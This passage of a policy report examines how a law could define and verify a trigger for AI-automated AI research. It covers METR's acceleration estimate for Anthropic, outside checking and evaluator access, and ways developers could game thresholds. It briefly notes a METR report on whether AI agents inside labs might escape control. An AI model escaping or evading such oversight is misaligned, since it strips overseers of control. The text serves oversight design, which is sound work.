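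Another problem is that the 1.9 is an average over the year since October 2025, whereas the 80% describes October 2026. METR thinks that other causes played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025 and that AI's contribution grew over time. If AI's share of the extra progress rose steadily from 20% to 80% over the year while the total stayed at 1.9, its average share would be 50%, and the average acceleration due to AI would be 1.45. The 1.72 is therefore better read as a rough estimate of the current rate than as an average for the whole year.

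### Checking the estimate against researchers' uplift

Cotra gives a way to check whether it is plausible that AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. Models improve through more training compute and better software. If each contributed half of past progress and compute keeps growing at the old rate, software has to improve three times as fast as before to double the overall pace. If software contributed two-thirds of past progress, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast.

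If labour and experiment compute again have equal weight, labour has to rise by the square of the required speed-up in software. Cotra uses a software speed-up of 2 to 3 times, so labour has to rise 4 to 9 times. She then raises this to about 10 times, because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner and researchers need ever more help to keep the same pace.

An uplift of 10 is close to the average of 12 in Anthropic's informal staff polls, which are weak evidence, but far above Kwa's best guess of about 2.5. The same simple model assumes that compute and software contribute equally and that discoveries don't get harder. In it, an uplift of 2.5 speeds up overall progress by a factor of 1.3, and an uplift of 12 by a factor of 2.2. Both results lie within METR's range, so the check shows that METR's conclusion is possible but does little to narrow the range.

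### Whether progress has doubled

The evidence supports different answers depending on how a law words the question.

| Wording of the test | Relevant figure | Met in October 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| The central estimate of the slope ratio is at least 2 | 1.9 | No |
| The whole 95% interval is above 2 | 1.5 to 2.8 | No |
| The 95% interval includes 2 | 1.5 to 2.8 | Yes |
| An assessor judges that progress has about doubled | About 2 | Yes |
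| AI alone has doubled the old rate | About 1.7 | No |
| Progress has about doubled, and AI is probably the main cause | About 2, most of it due to AI | Yes |

A "more likely than not" standard would be no easier to apply. Treating the confidence interval as a rough probability distribution gives about a 40% chance that the true slope ratio is above 2. METR evidently raised its overall judgement a little because of the unpublished evidence, which could be enough to bring that chance above 50%.

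Anthropic and METR had already had a similar dispute over Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

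In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR also concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

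The difference between 1.97 and 2 makes no practical difference to safety, but under a statute it could determine whether a company has to give up a fifth of its computing power. A law could at least specify how to round. If the threshold were 2.0 and results were rounded to one decimal place, 1.97 would meet it.

### The break date and the baseline

METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on its analysis choices. Any such analysis involves choosing a date for the break. Suppose a company's index rises by 6, 6, 7, 7, 13 and 14 points in six successive half-years. With the break after the fourth half-year, the index rises 13 points a year before the break and 27 after, a ratio of 2.1. Moving the break six months in either direction lowers the ratio to 1.8. An analyst who chooses the date after seeing the data will therefore tend to find too large a change.

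Epoch AI handles this by comparing several descriptions of the same data, including a single straight line, a line that may bend once, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and several kinds of curve. It uses a statistical criterion to accept a bend only if the bend improves the fit enough to justify the added complexity. A regulator could require the same test, or the law could specify the date.

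The result depends just as much on the baseline. METR warns that it may have given too little weight to reasons why Anthropic's growth was unusually slow from 2023 to 2025. One possible reason is that Anthropic had no reasoning model for much of that period. It released its first in February 2025, months after OpenAI. If a normal growth rate would have been 20% higher than the baseline, the slope ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.6.

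METR's ratio falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

A company's own past is also a questionable standard for a law that applies to the whole industry. A developer that goes from 10 points a year to 20 has doubled its pace, while one that goes from 15 to 25 has sped up by only two-thirds, even though it is now improving faster. A baseline drawn from all frontier developers would treat them alike, but it would miss a sudden change at a company that had been behind.

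### What the index counts

The AECI mostly covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and AI has improved especially quickly on such tasks, so the AECI could overstate progress on other work. METR therefore limits its main conclusion to well-specified tasks and is less sure what the acceleration means for broader work. But METR has also seen evidence that growth in the AECI sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

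The answer also depends on whether unreleased models count. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, the document in which Anthropic describes that model's abilities and risks, gave an acceleration of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it added newer models that the company had not released, as Infobae explains. Three of them finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

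A rule about research automation should count internal models, because even before release they may help build their successors. Anthropic's August report covered one internal model that was "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

### A lasting acceleration or a single jump

Sceptics can accept that Anthropic's models improved quickly in 2026 and still doubt that the underlying rate of progress changed. Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the old trend, or about five months ahead of it. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only 1 point above the trend, within the margin of error. Someone who looked only at released models could conclude that Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued as before.

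Opus 4.7 is weaker evidence for this than it seems. It did not advance the frontier, because Mythos Preview was already more capable, and Anthropic's method excludes such models when calculating the slope.

A jump could come from training a larger model with more compute. *Over eight months of progress in two* speculates that Anthropic trained Mythos with about 10^27 operations. That would be roughly in line with the industry's longer trend but could be above the trend for Anthropic's own models, especially since leaked information described Mythos as part of a new tier larger than Opus. If extra compute caused the jump, progress could slow again once compute growth returned to its usual rate.

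The Mythos jump of 5.8 points can explain only part of METR's result. On the old trend, Anthropic would have gained 13.6 points in a year. Adding the jump makes 19.4, which is 1.4 times the old trend. Over two years, the ratio would fall to 1.2 if nothing else changed. A ratio of 1.9 requires about 12 points above the old trend in the first year, so more than half of the extra gain must have come from something other than the jump. These figures compare only start and end points, and fitted lines would give slightly different numbers.

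Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the single-jump reading is valid for public models, but that the unreleased models' scores rule it out. The training records METR had access to also make compute a less likely explanation for the year as a whole than outside estimates alone would suggest, though people who can't see those records can't check this.

### Why Epoch's public index looks steadier

In Epoch's September 2026 figures, the best score on its own index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and that rate did not double in late 2025. The two indices measure different things, so this doesn't contradict METR's finding.

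Epoch tracks the best public model from any developer, so one company can double its pace while the industry's frontier advances steadily, particularly if that company started behind or its rivals slowed down. METR's lower ratio of 1.4 for all developers is consistent with this, although METR's calculation may differ from Epoch's in other ways.

A growing delay between training and release can also hide an acceleration. A constant three-month delay shifts the public trend by three months but doesn't change its slope. If the delay grows from two months to five over a year, however, the public sees only nine months of internal progress in twelve months, and an internal ratio of 1.9 looks like 1.4.

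The benchmarks also differ. *Over eight months of progress in two* suggests that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would raise its scores relative to Epoch's independent ones. A regulator could test this by having an outside evaluator run a fixed set of private benchmarks on the company's old and new models, including unreleased ones. If the slope ratio on those benchmarks were much lower than on the company's own, the company's figure would probably be inflated.

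Public data are still useful to a regulator because anyone can check them. A clear acceleration on Epoch's index would justify an inspection of several developers at once. But a steady public trend is poor evidence that no company has sped up internally.

### A speed test that the evidence could support

The lower end of METR's interval is 1.5, so in October a developer would have had trouble arguing that a threshold of 1.5 had not been met, but could easily have disputed that a threshold of 2 had been. Similarly, METR could defend the claim that AI caused most of the extra speed more easily than the claim that AI caused 80% of it. A law's trigger could require a slope ratio of at least 1.5 and a finding that AI probably caused at least half of the increase. This would avoid multiplying two uncertain numbers to determine whether AI alone had doubled the rate.

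The law would also have to let the assessor use more than an index, because a change in slope takes a long time to show up in one. If models appear at a steady pace and their scores scatter by the same amount, halving the period after the break makes the later slope nearly three times as uncertain (2^1.5, or about 2.8). METR had a year of data and still got an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With six months, it might not have been able to distinguish a doubling from no change. Internal records of algorithmic efficiency could show an acceleration sooner, but they are among a developer's most sensitive information.

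## Checking the developer's figures from outside

An outside checker has to establish that the developer handed over all the relevant records, calculated the figure as the rule defines it, and drew a conclusion that the figure supports. A developer can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, if it leaves its best unreleased model out of a capability index, the rate of progress will come out too low even if every calculation is correct.

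### METR's reviews of two risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports on how dangerous it believes its models are. The February 2026 report rated the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development as very low. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

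METR objected to the weak survey evidence and the neglect of acceleration before full automation. It also found that Anthropic's summary of the survey results had wrongly counted one person's blank answer as a negative one.

A single answer rarely changes the result much. If nobody in a random sample of 20 staff says yes, up to 14% of all staff might still say yes (at 95% confidence). With a sample of 19, the limit is 15%. But a reader who sees only the summary can't find a mistake in one answer, so a checker needs the individual answers. The example also shows why METR wanted a larger sample.

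METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It relied on evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. A regulator could not count on having similar evidence for a model that a company uses only internally.

METR published two versions of this review, one of the report as it first received it and one that allowed for changes Anthropic was expected to make. It told readers to rely on the first. A statute should require reviewers to publish a review of the report as they first received it. Otherwise, a company could keep revising its report until the reviewer approved, and nobody else would learn what had been wrong with it.

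The November review of the August report also accepted that the risk was low, but called it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. One likely reason is the estimate of just under 2, which Brinsa reports appeared only in the private version. According to KSL, Anthropic's redactions also limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates.

If METR had reported only whether it agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion, both reports would have passed. A regulator needs a separate finding on each of the three checks, and another on whether the company has crossed the threshold.

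### What METR could see

METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic was a separate project with much deeper access. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, METR lists internal documents on research that AI had done autonomously, figures for spending on AI agents, and records of which staff were credited with which advances. Those records could help a checker judge how much of the progress came from AI. METR also saw sample tasks from the internal benchmarks, so it could check what the scores measured.

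The 15 or so interviews with key staff covered a wide range of topics set in advance but excluded particularly sensitive subjects. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

Two Anthropic researchers collected much of the data, did analysis and gave feedback. METR believed the two knew more about measuring the acceleration than almost anyone else at the company. Relying on them was probably the quickest way to understand unfamiliar records, but it was a weak test of whether the records were complete, because the company's own staff chose what to collect.

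A few interviews are unlikely to reveal a training run that is missing from a company's records. Suppose 2% of the company's researchers know about the run. If a checker interviews 15 researchers at random and they all speak freely, there is only a 26% chance that at least one of them knows about it (1 − 0.98^15). Interviewing senior staff may work better, but only if they are willing to mention the run.

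A checker who wants to match a list of models against training logs needs the names that appear in the logs, but the developer may supply different ones. The Indian Express quotes METR as saying that Anthropic gave it codenames for the unreleased models and that it understood Anthropic's internal codenames to be different.

### What the public could not see

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and the public version omits most of the key evidence, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted material, which they did.

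The redaction statement, in uncutnews's translation, describes a table showing which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. The public therefore had to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR considered ideal.

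In his statement, carried by ETV Bharat, McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but he defended them. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks METR was worried about.

The main reply is that other researchers cannot test a verdict that comes without evidence. In September, before the redactions, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report at all.

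McCandlish's argument is strong for redacting a description of a new training method. It is weaker for redacting a growth rate or a total, from which rivals might learn that something had worked but not how to copy it. The same redactions serve both commercial and safety purposes, so an outsider can't tell which purpose explains a particular redaction. Anthropic could state a reason for each one, and someone outside Anthropic could settle disputes.

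Other METR projects have involved much less secrecy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It found that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The report probably required less secrecy because it examined whether agents might escape control. A research-automation trigger will usually need evidence about why research has sped up, which is close to a list of the company's most valuable discoveries.

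### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside the company and doesn't have to wait for the next report. Anthropic promised in September 2026 to accept such evaluators, and OpenAI said it would do the same. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access".

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, gives the terms of METR's access. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may dispute these in public without revealing the redacted material. These terms are better than those of the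 acceleration assessment, which let Anthropic redact anything non-public.

Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits to the evaluator. The restriction on architecture matters for a trigger based on AI-attributable acceleration, because if people at the company invent a better architecture that the evaluator can't see, the evaluator may wrongly credit the resulting progress to AI.

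Most evaluators get less access than METR does. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August report, is in this tier. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. METR is in the top tier and has similar publication rights.

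Reuters reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, although one source said Anthropic had since become more open. In a later article on pacing the frontier, Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the companies are not giving the full access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect.

Another objection is that the team is too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. Large banks have whole teams of resident examiners who rotate and follow long-established procedures. Krell expects the six evaluators to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and wants the team to grow as the models become more capable.

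He is probably right about a general safety audit, but checking a trigger is a smaller job. Six people have about 3,000 working hours a quarter. The 22 comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose as a pilot would take about 1,000 hours, and having people re-rate 1,000 tasks for an automation index would take 250. That leaves 1,750 hours for checking records, repeating calculations and interviewing staff.

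Embedded evaluators are well placed to notice an unannounced model or a sudden change in how closely people supervise agents. They are less likely to catch something that staff deliberately keep out of the systems evaluators can see. After months in the same office, evaluators may come to share the company's assumptions, which is a good reason to rotate them.

### Licensed auditors

Financial auditing offers a more formal model. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created a board to register and inspect the firms that audit public companies. The Act also bars these firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. An auditor who approves bad accounts can lose the right to practise, while a careless AI evaluator today mainly risks a damaged reputation.

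Cotra thinks it may be too early to talk of "auditing" AI risk. Companies don't make standardised safety claims that someone can cleanly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports independent audits of risk reports. Mowshowitz warns that someone has to decide what the reports must contain, and that a company could probably game them if it wanted to.

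Cotra's objection is weaker for records of AI research automation, because an auditor can count chip-hours, AI-led tasks and human reviews without settling how dangerous a model is. A licence could therefore cover the first two checks now, completeness and calculation, while specialist evaluators judge what the figures mean. A licensed auditor would be good at finding missing records and arithmetic errors but might approve a correctly calculated index that measures the wrong thing. A state law that requires audits will not solve this by itself, because auditors would still need a standard to apply.

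### Whistleblowers

An employee may know about a false record that no auditor thought to look for. California's SB 53 protects some staff at frontier developers who report a serious danger or a breach of that law. Its special protections mainly cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who notices that the company has logged a training run as customer service might not qualify.

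A research-automation law could cover all staff and contractors and make it illegal to file false figures, so that reporting false figures would count as reporting a crime or violation. It should also override confidentiality agreements that stop staff from talking to the regulator. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews, which would let people speak without approaching anyone first.

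Whistleblowers can expose deliberate deception, but nobody can count on one coming forward, especially at a company where staff hold valuable shares. They are also unlikely to report an honest mistake they haven't noticed. Automation makes this worse, because if agents run an experiment from start to finish, there may be no employee who knows what happened.

### Liability to investors

Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met its threshold, and such a filing has legal consequences that a blog post may not have. Under the US Securities Act of 1933, people who buy newly registered shares can sue if the registration statement contained an important falsehood or an omission that made it misleading. They generally don't have to prove that the company intended to deceive them.

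A statement about expected progress is harder to challenge than one about past sales. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it proves wrong. A company can still be liable if it leaves out facts about the basis for its opinion and the omission misleads investors. Anthropic's finding depended partly on what it expected from future models, so a court would probably look at what evidence the company had and how it described it.

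This kind of liability is better at discouraging exaggeration than understatement. Investors usually like to hear that a company is improving its models quickly, but a developer that wants to avoid a trigger has a reason to report slower progress. The law would become more useful once the duties were expensive, because investors would then want to know how close the company was to the threshold and might sue if it had concealed a private estimate just below it. But lawsuits usually follow a loss and take years, so they can punish a false figure but are unlikely to help a regulator act in time.

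### Evidence from outside the company

Outsiders can gather some evidence without the developer's cooperation. Satellite images and grid connections show roughly how large a data centre is, but not whether its chips are used to serve customers or to run research agents. A company that stops hiring research engineers while its output grows may have automated their work or may have hired enough of them the year before.

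Release dates are worse still. Anyone who relied on them would have missed the unreleased models that raised METR's estimate of acceleration.

Suppliers have better evidence. Financial auditors ask a company's bank to confirm its balance, and an auditor of AI research could ask cloud providers how many chip-hours they sold to the developer. If the providers' invoices show 100 million chip-hours and the developer's records account for 88 million, the missing 12 million could include a large training run. This works less well for a developer that owns its data centres, though electricity bills would give a rough total. These checks don't show how much of the work AI did, but they make it harder for a developer to leave a large project out of its records.

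### Who appoints and pays the checker

Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it. METR accepts no payment for this work and is funded by donations. But it discloses that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and free tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. The access probably matters more than the value of the tokens, because a developer that dislikes a review can decline to invite the evaluator back, and donations cannot replace the lost access.

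Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, can request an outside review of a risk report. Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the trust had not requested one when the August report came out. An optional review is a poor basis for a legal duty because the people who can request it may choose not to.

A regulator could instead appoint the checker from an approved list and pay it from a levy on all frontier developers. The developer could object to a conflict of interest but could not choose a replacement. A fixed term of, say, two years would let the checker learn the company's systems without worrying about renewal. However, few organisations have the skills, and many of the people with them have worked for a frontier developer or hope to. The regulator would have to ban shareholdings and impose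 a waiting period before a checker could take a job at a company it had assessed.

The checkers' political independence also matters, because a government that wanted to favour one company could appoint a lenient checker for it and a strict one for its rivals. Published reasons for each appointment and a right of appeal would make this harder to do unnoticed.

### Getting the full report to a regulator

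Mowshowitz endorses a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic to find out what it knows. A subpoena could cover the full METR report and the information Anthropic withheld from METR. But legislators would have to decide to issue one each time, and a company could contest it for months.

A standing duty to file would be quicker. The checker would send the full report to the regulator on the same day it sends it to the developer, so the developer could not redact the regulator's copy. US law already makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets without authority, and exempts trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests. Reports filed with a state regulator would need equivalent protections.

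The regulator would then hold a document worth stealing. To reduce that risk, its staff could read the most sensitive evidence at the developer's offices and take away only a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. If anyone later changed the file, its hash would no longer match the one the regulator kept. A few of the staff would need to understand AI research well enough to question what they read, since they couldn't take the evidence to an outside expert.

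The regulator, rather than the developer, should decide what to publish. At a minimum, the public should get the trigger's figure, its margin of error and each of the checker's findings. The private estimate in Anthropic's August report would have met this standard without revealing any research methods.

### One reporting period, step by step

A quarterly check could work as follows.

1. Before the quarter starts, the regulator appoints the checker and fixes the definitions, the baseline and the list of records. The developer lists every model that it is training or using internally, under the names that appear in its logs.
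2. During the quarter, the checker has continuous access and picks random days on which to copy records or take hashes of them. Staff have a private way to contact the checker.
3. Two weeks after the quarter ends, the developer files its records and its own calculation. A senior executive signs a statement that the records are complete.
4. By week five, the checker has compared the records with suppliers' invoices, training logs and its own copies. It also interviews randomly chosen staff. The developer gets one week to explain any gap.
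5. By week seven, the checker has recalculated the figure from the raw data and had people re-rate a random sample of tasks. It reports how far the result moves under other reasonable choices.
6. In week eight, the checker sends its findings to the developer and the regulator. It states separately whether the records are complete, whether the calculation is correct, whether the developer's conclusion follows and whether the figure meets the threshold.
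7. By week nine, the developer has replied and marked its trade secrets. The checker may correct factual errors, but the regulator keeps the original findings.
8. By week ten, the regulator has decided whether the trigger has fired and published its reasons. If the developer could not account for a gap, the regulator says how large the gap is and whether it could have changed the result.

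## Preventing gaming and corporate restructuring around the trigger

A checker can catch a company that omits a training run from its records, but a company that keeps accurate records and arranges its work to stay below the threshold is harder to deal with. Employers and banks have often done this when crossing a size limit would bring expensive duties, and economists have measured the extent of this avoidance.

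### Reasons to report too little or too much

Under the hypothetical 40% rule, a developer that spends $8 billion a year on computing would have to devote $1.6 billion of that to safety research. Delaying the trigger by one quarter would free $400 million of computing for other work. Banks have changed their behaviour to avoid far smaller costs. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks under the 2019 Tailoring Framework* (2026) cites an estimate that crossing a $50 billion asset threshold cost a bank about $1 million a year in extra compliance, and banks still clustered below it.

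A company that is selling shares or competing for staff may prefer a high figure. Anthropic declared its threshold met nine days before its shares began trading on 19 November. The blog Tech Trenches argues that the company's warnings in 2026 repeatedly came close to product launches and financing events, but admits it cannot prove the timing was deliberate. METR's assessment had also supported Anthropic's conclusion five days before the declaration, so the company was probably not just exaggerating. Caution can also help with hiring. Amodei writes, in a passage quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, that many recruits joined because Anthropic was known for some responsible practice.

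Over-reporting does the most harm if one developer's figure can trigger duties for the whole industry, because a rich company can afford those duties more easily than a challenger can. A law can avoid this by having each developer's figure trigger duties only for that developer.

A company might also give investors a high figure for research automation and the regulator a low one. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic has already written one framework to comply with SB 53 and keeps another "for real". A law could require developers to file every such figure they give to investors or recruits, and to explain any difference from the official one.

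### What companies do near a threshold

In France, a firm's duties grow sharply at 50 employees, when it must set up a works council, a health and safety committee and a profit-sharing plan, among other things. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used tax records of French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found many more manufacturers with 49 employees than with 50. About 12% of firms with 49 employees stayed at exactly that size for two years running, compared with 4% of those with 47 and 2% of those with 52. The paper estimates that the duties cost firms the same as a 2.3% tax on labour.

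The headcount was an average of four quarter-end counts, close to the measure most of the regulations use. A firm could not get below 50 by dismissing someone for one day, so many firms probably did hold back their growth.

US banks behaved similarly after the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which subjected banks above $10 billion in assets to a new supervisor, a cap on debit-card fees and annual stress tests. *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, compares bank sizes in roughly the five years before and after the Act. Among quarterly observations between $9 billion and $11 billion, the share below $10 billion rose from 48% to 77%. The share of banks just below the threshold that crossed it and stayed above for a year fell from 15% to 7%. Bank sizes did not shift this way in the ranges on either side.

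From 2020, regulators replaced the $50 billion threshold for large banks with new ones, including at $100 billion and $250 billion. The Cleveland Fed found that clustering below $50 billion shrank, while upward crossings of that threshold roughly doubled. Clustering appeared below $100 billion and, less clearly, below $250 billion. Pandemic deposits and inflation also made banks bigger in those years, but that growth doesn't explain why the clustering moved.

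Avoiding a threshold can hurt the people a rule is meant to help. *Strategically Staying Small* (Cespedes, Nickerson and Parra, 2022) studied a $250 million threshold in a US law that encourages lending in poorer areas. Banks near the threshold slowed their growth and rejected more loan applications in those areas. A developer close to the 40% threshold might stop using AI for safety research, which would lower AI's share without slowing the next model.

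Banks can also shrink their balance sheets for a few days. International rules make the largest banks hold extra capital according to a score based mostly on year-end balance sheets. Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik (2021), in *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, estimated quarterly scores for European banks from 2014 to 2020. Without the year-end dip, up to 13 banks would have faced higher requirements in at least one year, including three that stayed off the list of banks that must hold extra capital. The 13 banks saved an estimated €31 billion of capital a year.

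Some of the dip might have happened anyway, because customers also do less business at year-end. *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework* (Naylor, Corrias and Welz, 2024) tried to separate the causes by comparing 70 large banks before and after the capital rule took effect in 2016, and by comparing banks near a threshold with banks further away. The rule explained about half of the year-end fall in certain derivatives, or some €30 trillion in contracts, even though these derivatives make up only 6.67% of a bank's score. Three industry groups, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, told regulators that the evidence of window dressing was not robust. But the difference between banks near a threshold and those further away is hard to explain by holidays or customer demand, which should affect both.

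The methods in these studies require many firms. Liberty Street Economics found no systematic evidence either way at the $50 billion and $250 billion thresholds, because only a handful of banks were near them. There are even fewer frontier developers, so a regulator will not be able to detect gaming from a cluster of companies near the threshold and will have to look for signs inside each company.

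### How a developer could stay below the threshold

| Part of the trigger | Move | Sign | Drafting remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Relabel capability research as safety or product work | Results of "safety" projects appear in the next model's training | Classify work by where its results are used |
| Level of automation | Add nominal human sign-off | Approvals take seconds and almost never change the work | Count a person's role only if they had the time, knowledge and authority to change the result |
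| Who is covered | Use affiliates, contractors or other countries | In-house records can't account for code or data used in training | Count all work that feeds the developer's models, wherever it happens |
| Total amount of work | Buy a company whose staff use little AI | AI's share drops in the quarter of the purchase | For a year, calculate the share with and without the new company, and use the higher result |
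| Baseline and tests | Choose a flattering comparison | Staff track progress with different tests from those in the official filing | Let the regulator fix the baseline, and run private tests on old and new models |
| Timing | Delay the formal assessment | The gap between a model's first internal use and its assessment grows | Start the deadline at first internal use, and presume that a late developer has met the threshold |

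Relabelling research tasks is tempting because a small change can be enough to keep a developer below the trigger. Suppose the trigger is 40%, the law doesn't count safety work, and AI leads 420 of a developer's 1,000 research tasks. If the developer relabels 50 of the AI-led tasks as safety work, AI's share falls from 42% to 39% (370 ÷ 950).

Anthropic's rules show how hard it is to police the boundary between capability research and safety research. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable, but safety, security and alignment work is exempt. Tech Trenches objects that the company decides which work is exempt, and that Amodei's essay does not say that anyone checks its decisions. Much research serves both safety and capability. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more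 reliably can make it safer and also more useful to the researchers building the next one. A law could treat mixed projects as capability research unless the outside checker agrees to exempt them.

A company could use nominal human sign-off to understate its level of automation. It could add a few check-ins to work at Epoch's "leads" level and claim that the work belongs one level lower, at "collaborates". If one person approves 200 experiments in an eight-hour day, each gets an average of 2.4 minutes. A checker could test the reviewers by inserting experiments with known flaws and counting how many they catch.

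If a company responds to the trigger by giving people real control, the trigger has succeeded. Liberty Street Economics similarly argues that discouraging banks from growing may be useful if large banks are dangerous. The law should penalise sign-offs that change nothing, but it should leave developers free to automate less.

Suppose another developer has 1,000 tasks and AI leads 450 of them. The developer moves 150 tasks to a subsidiary, including 130 that AI leads. AI's share at the parent falls from 45% to 38% (320 ÷ 850). The share at the subsidiary is 87%, but the subsidiary may be too small for the law to cover. If the work moves abroad, it is harder to inspect, but a government could require records of it as a condition of selling the finished model in its market.

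Mergers can distort the figures too. *Bright Lines* finds that banks approaching the $10 billion threshold are significantly more likely to buy another bank, and pay more for it. A merger can make a bank big enough to make crossing the threshold worthwhile. An AI developer could instead buy a company to stay below a threshold. If 450 of its 1,000 tasks were automated, adding 200 tasks done by people would lower the automated share from 45% to 37.5%.

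Choosing the baseline is an especially effective way to game the measurement, since METR's estimate for Anthropic depended heavily on choices in the analysis. A developer could also train less on the kinds of task the official tests cover, which would make its progress look slower without affecting most research.

Delaying an assessment is an effective way to game the trigger because automation can rise quickly. AI's share of Anthropic's research grew by four or five percentage points a month during 2026, so a three-month delay could conceal a rise of 12 to 15 points. A rule that applies once a company "determines" that it has met a threshold makes delay easy, because the company can choose not to make the determination.

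### Changing the rule instead of the behaviour

A company can also avoid a rule it set for itself by changing the rule. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to stop training a model that reached a dangerous threshold unless the company could be sure the model would be safe. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member defended the new policy as more flexible.

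Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, thinks it was a mistake to make specific commitments and prefers aspirational goals. He was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments. Anthropic says the old policy led it to develop stronger safeguards and encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt their own frameworks. But the policy did not produce agreement about how dangerous particular models were, and government action was slow.

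In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on and made it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. He adds that the company had already changed some requirements when they became inconvenient. The old policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without adequate ones, but Anthropic then had to acknowledge the overall risk and make a serious case to the US government for regulation. Under the new policy, Anthropic may pass a dangerous threshold first.

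Even some critics think Anthropic was right to abandon the old rule. Oliver Habryka, whom Mowshowitz quotes, calls the rule "obviously unworkable" and says Anthropic should never have published it, but he still wants the company held accountable. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had broken the commitment.

Anthropic removed its entry-level research threshold just as it was finding it hard to rule out that its models had reached it. The timing is awkward, but none of this proves that Anthropic changed the policy to escape a particular finding. Anthropic did declare the new threshold met in November, which counts against the idea that it was simply avoiding such findings. But that declaration had much milder consequences than a halt to training, and a company can more easily admit to crossing a threshold when the consequences are minor.

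A statute would address Anthropic's stated reason because it would also bind competitors, at least within one country. It would also stop a company from editing the threshold itself, though the company could still lobby to change it. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Trouble with Bright Lines in Financial Regulation* warns that firms lobby to move, preserve or evade a threshold as soon as a legislature creates one. In October 2026, Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. An Anthropic policy lead later said the company would revise that language, and Amodei wrote in November that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

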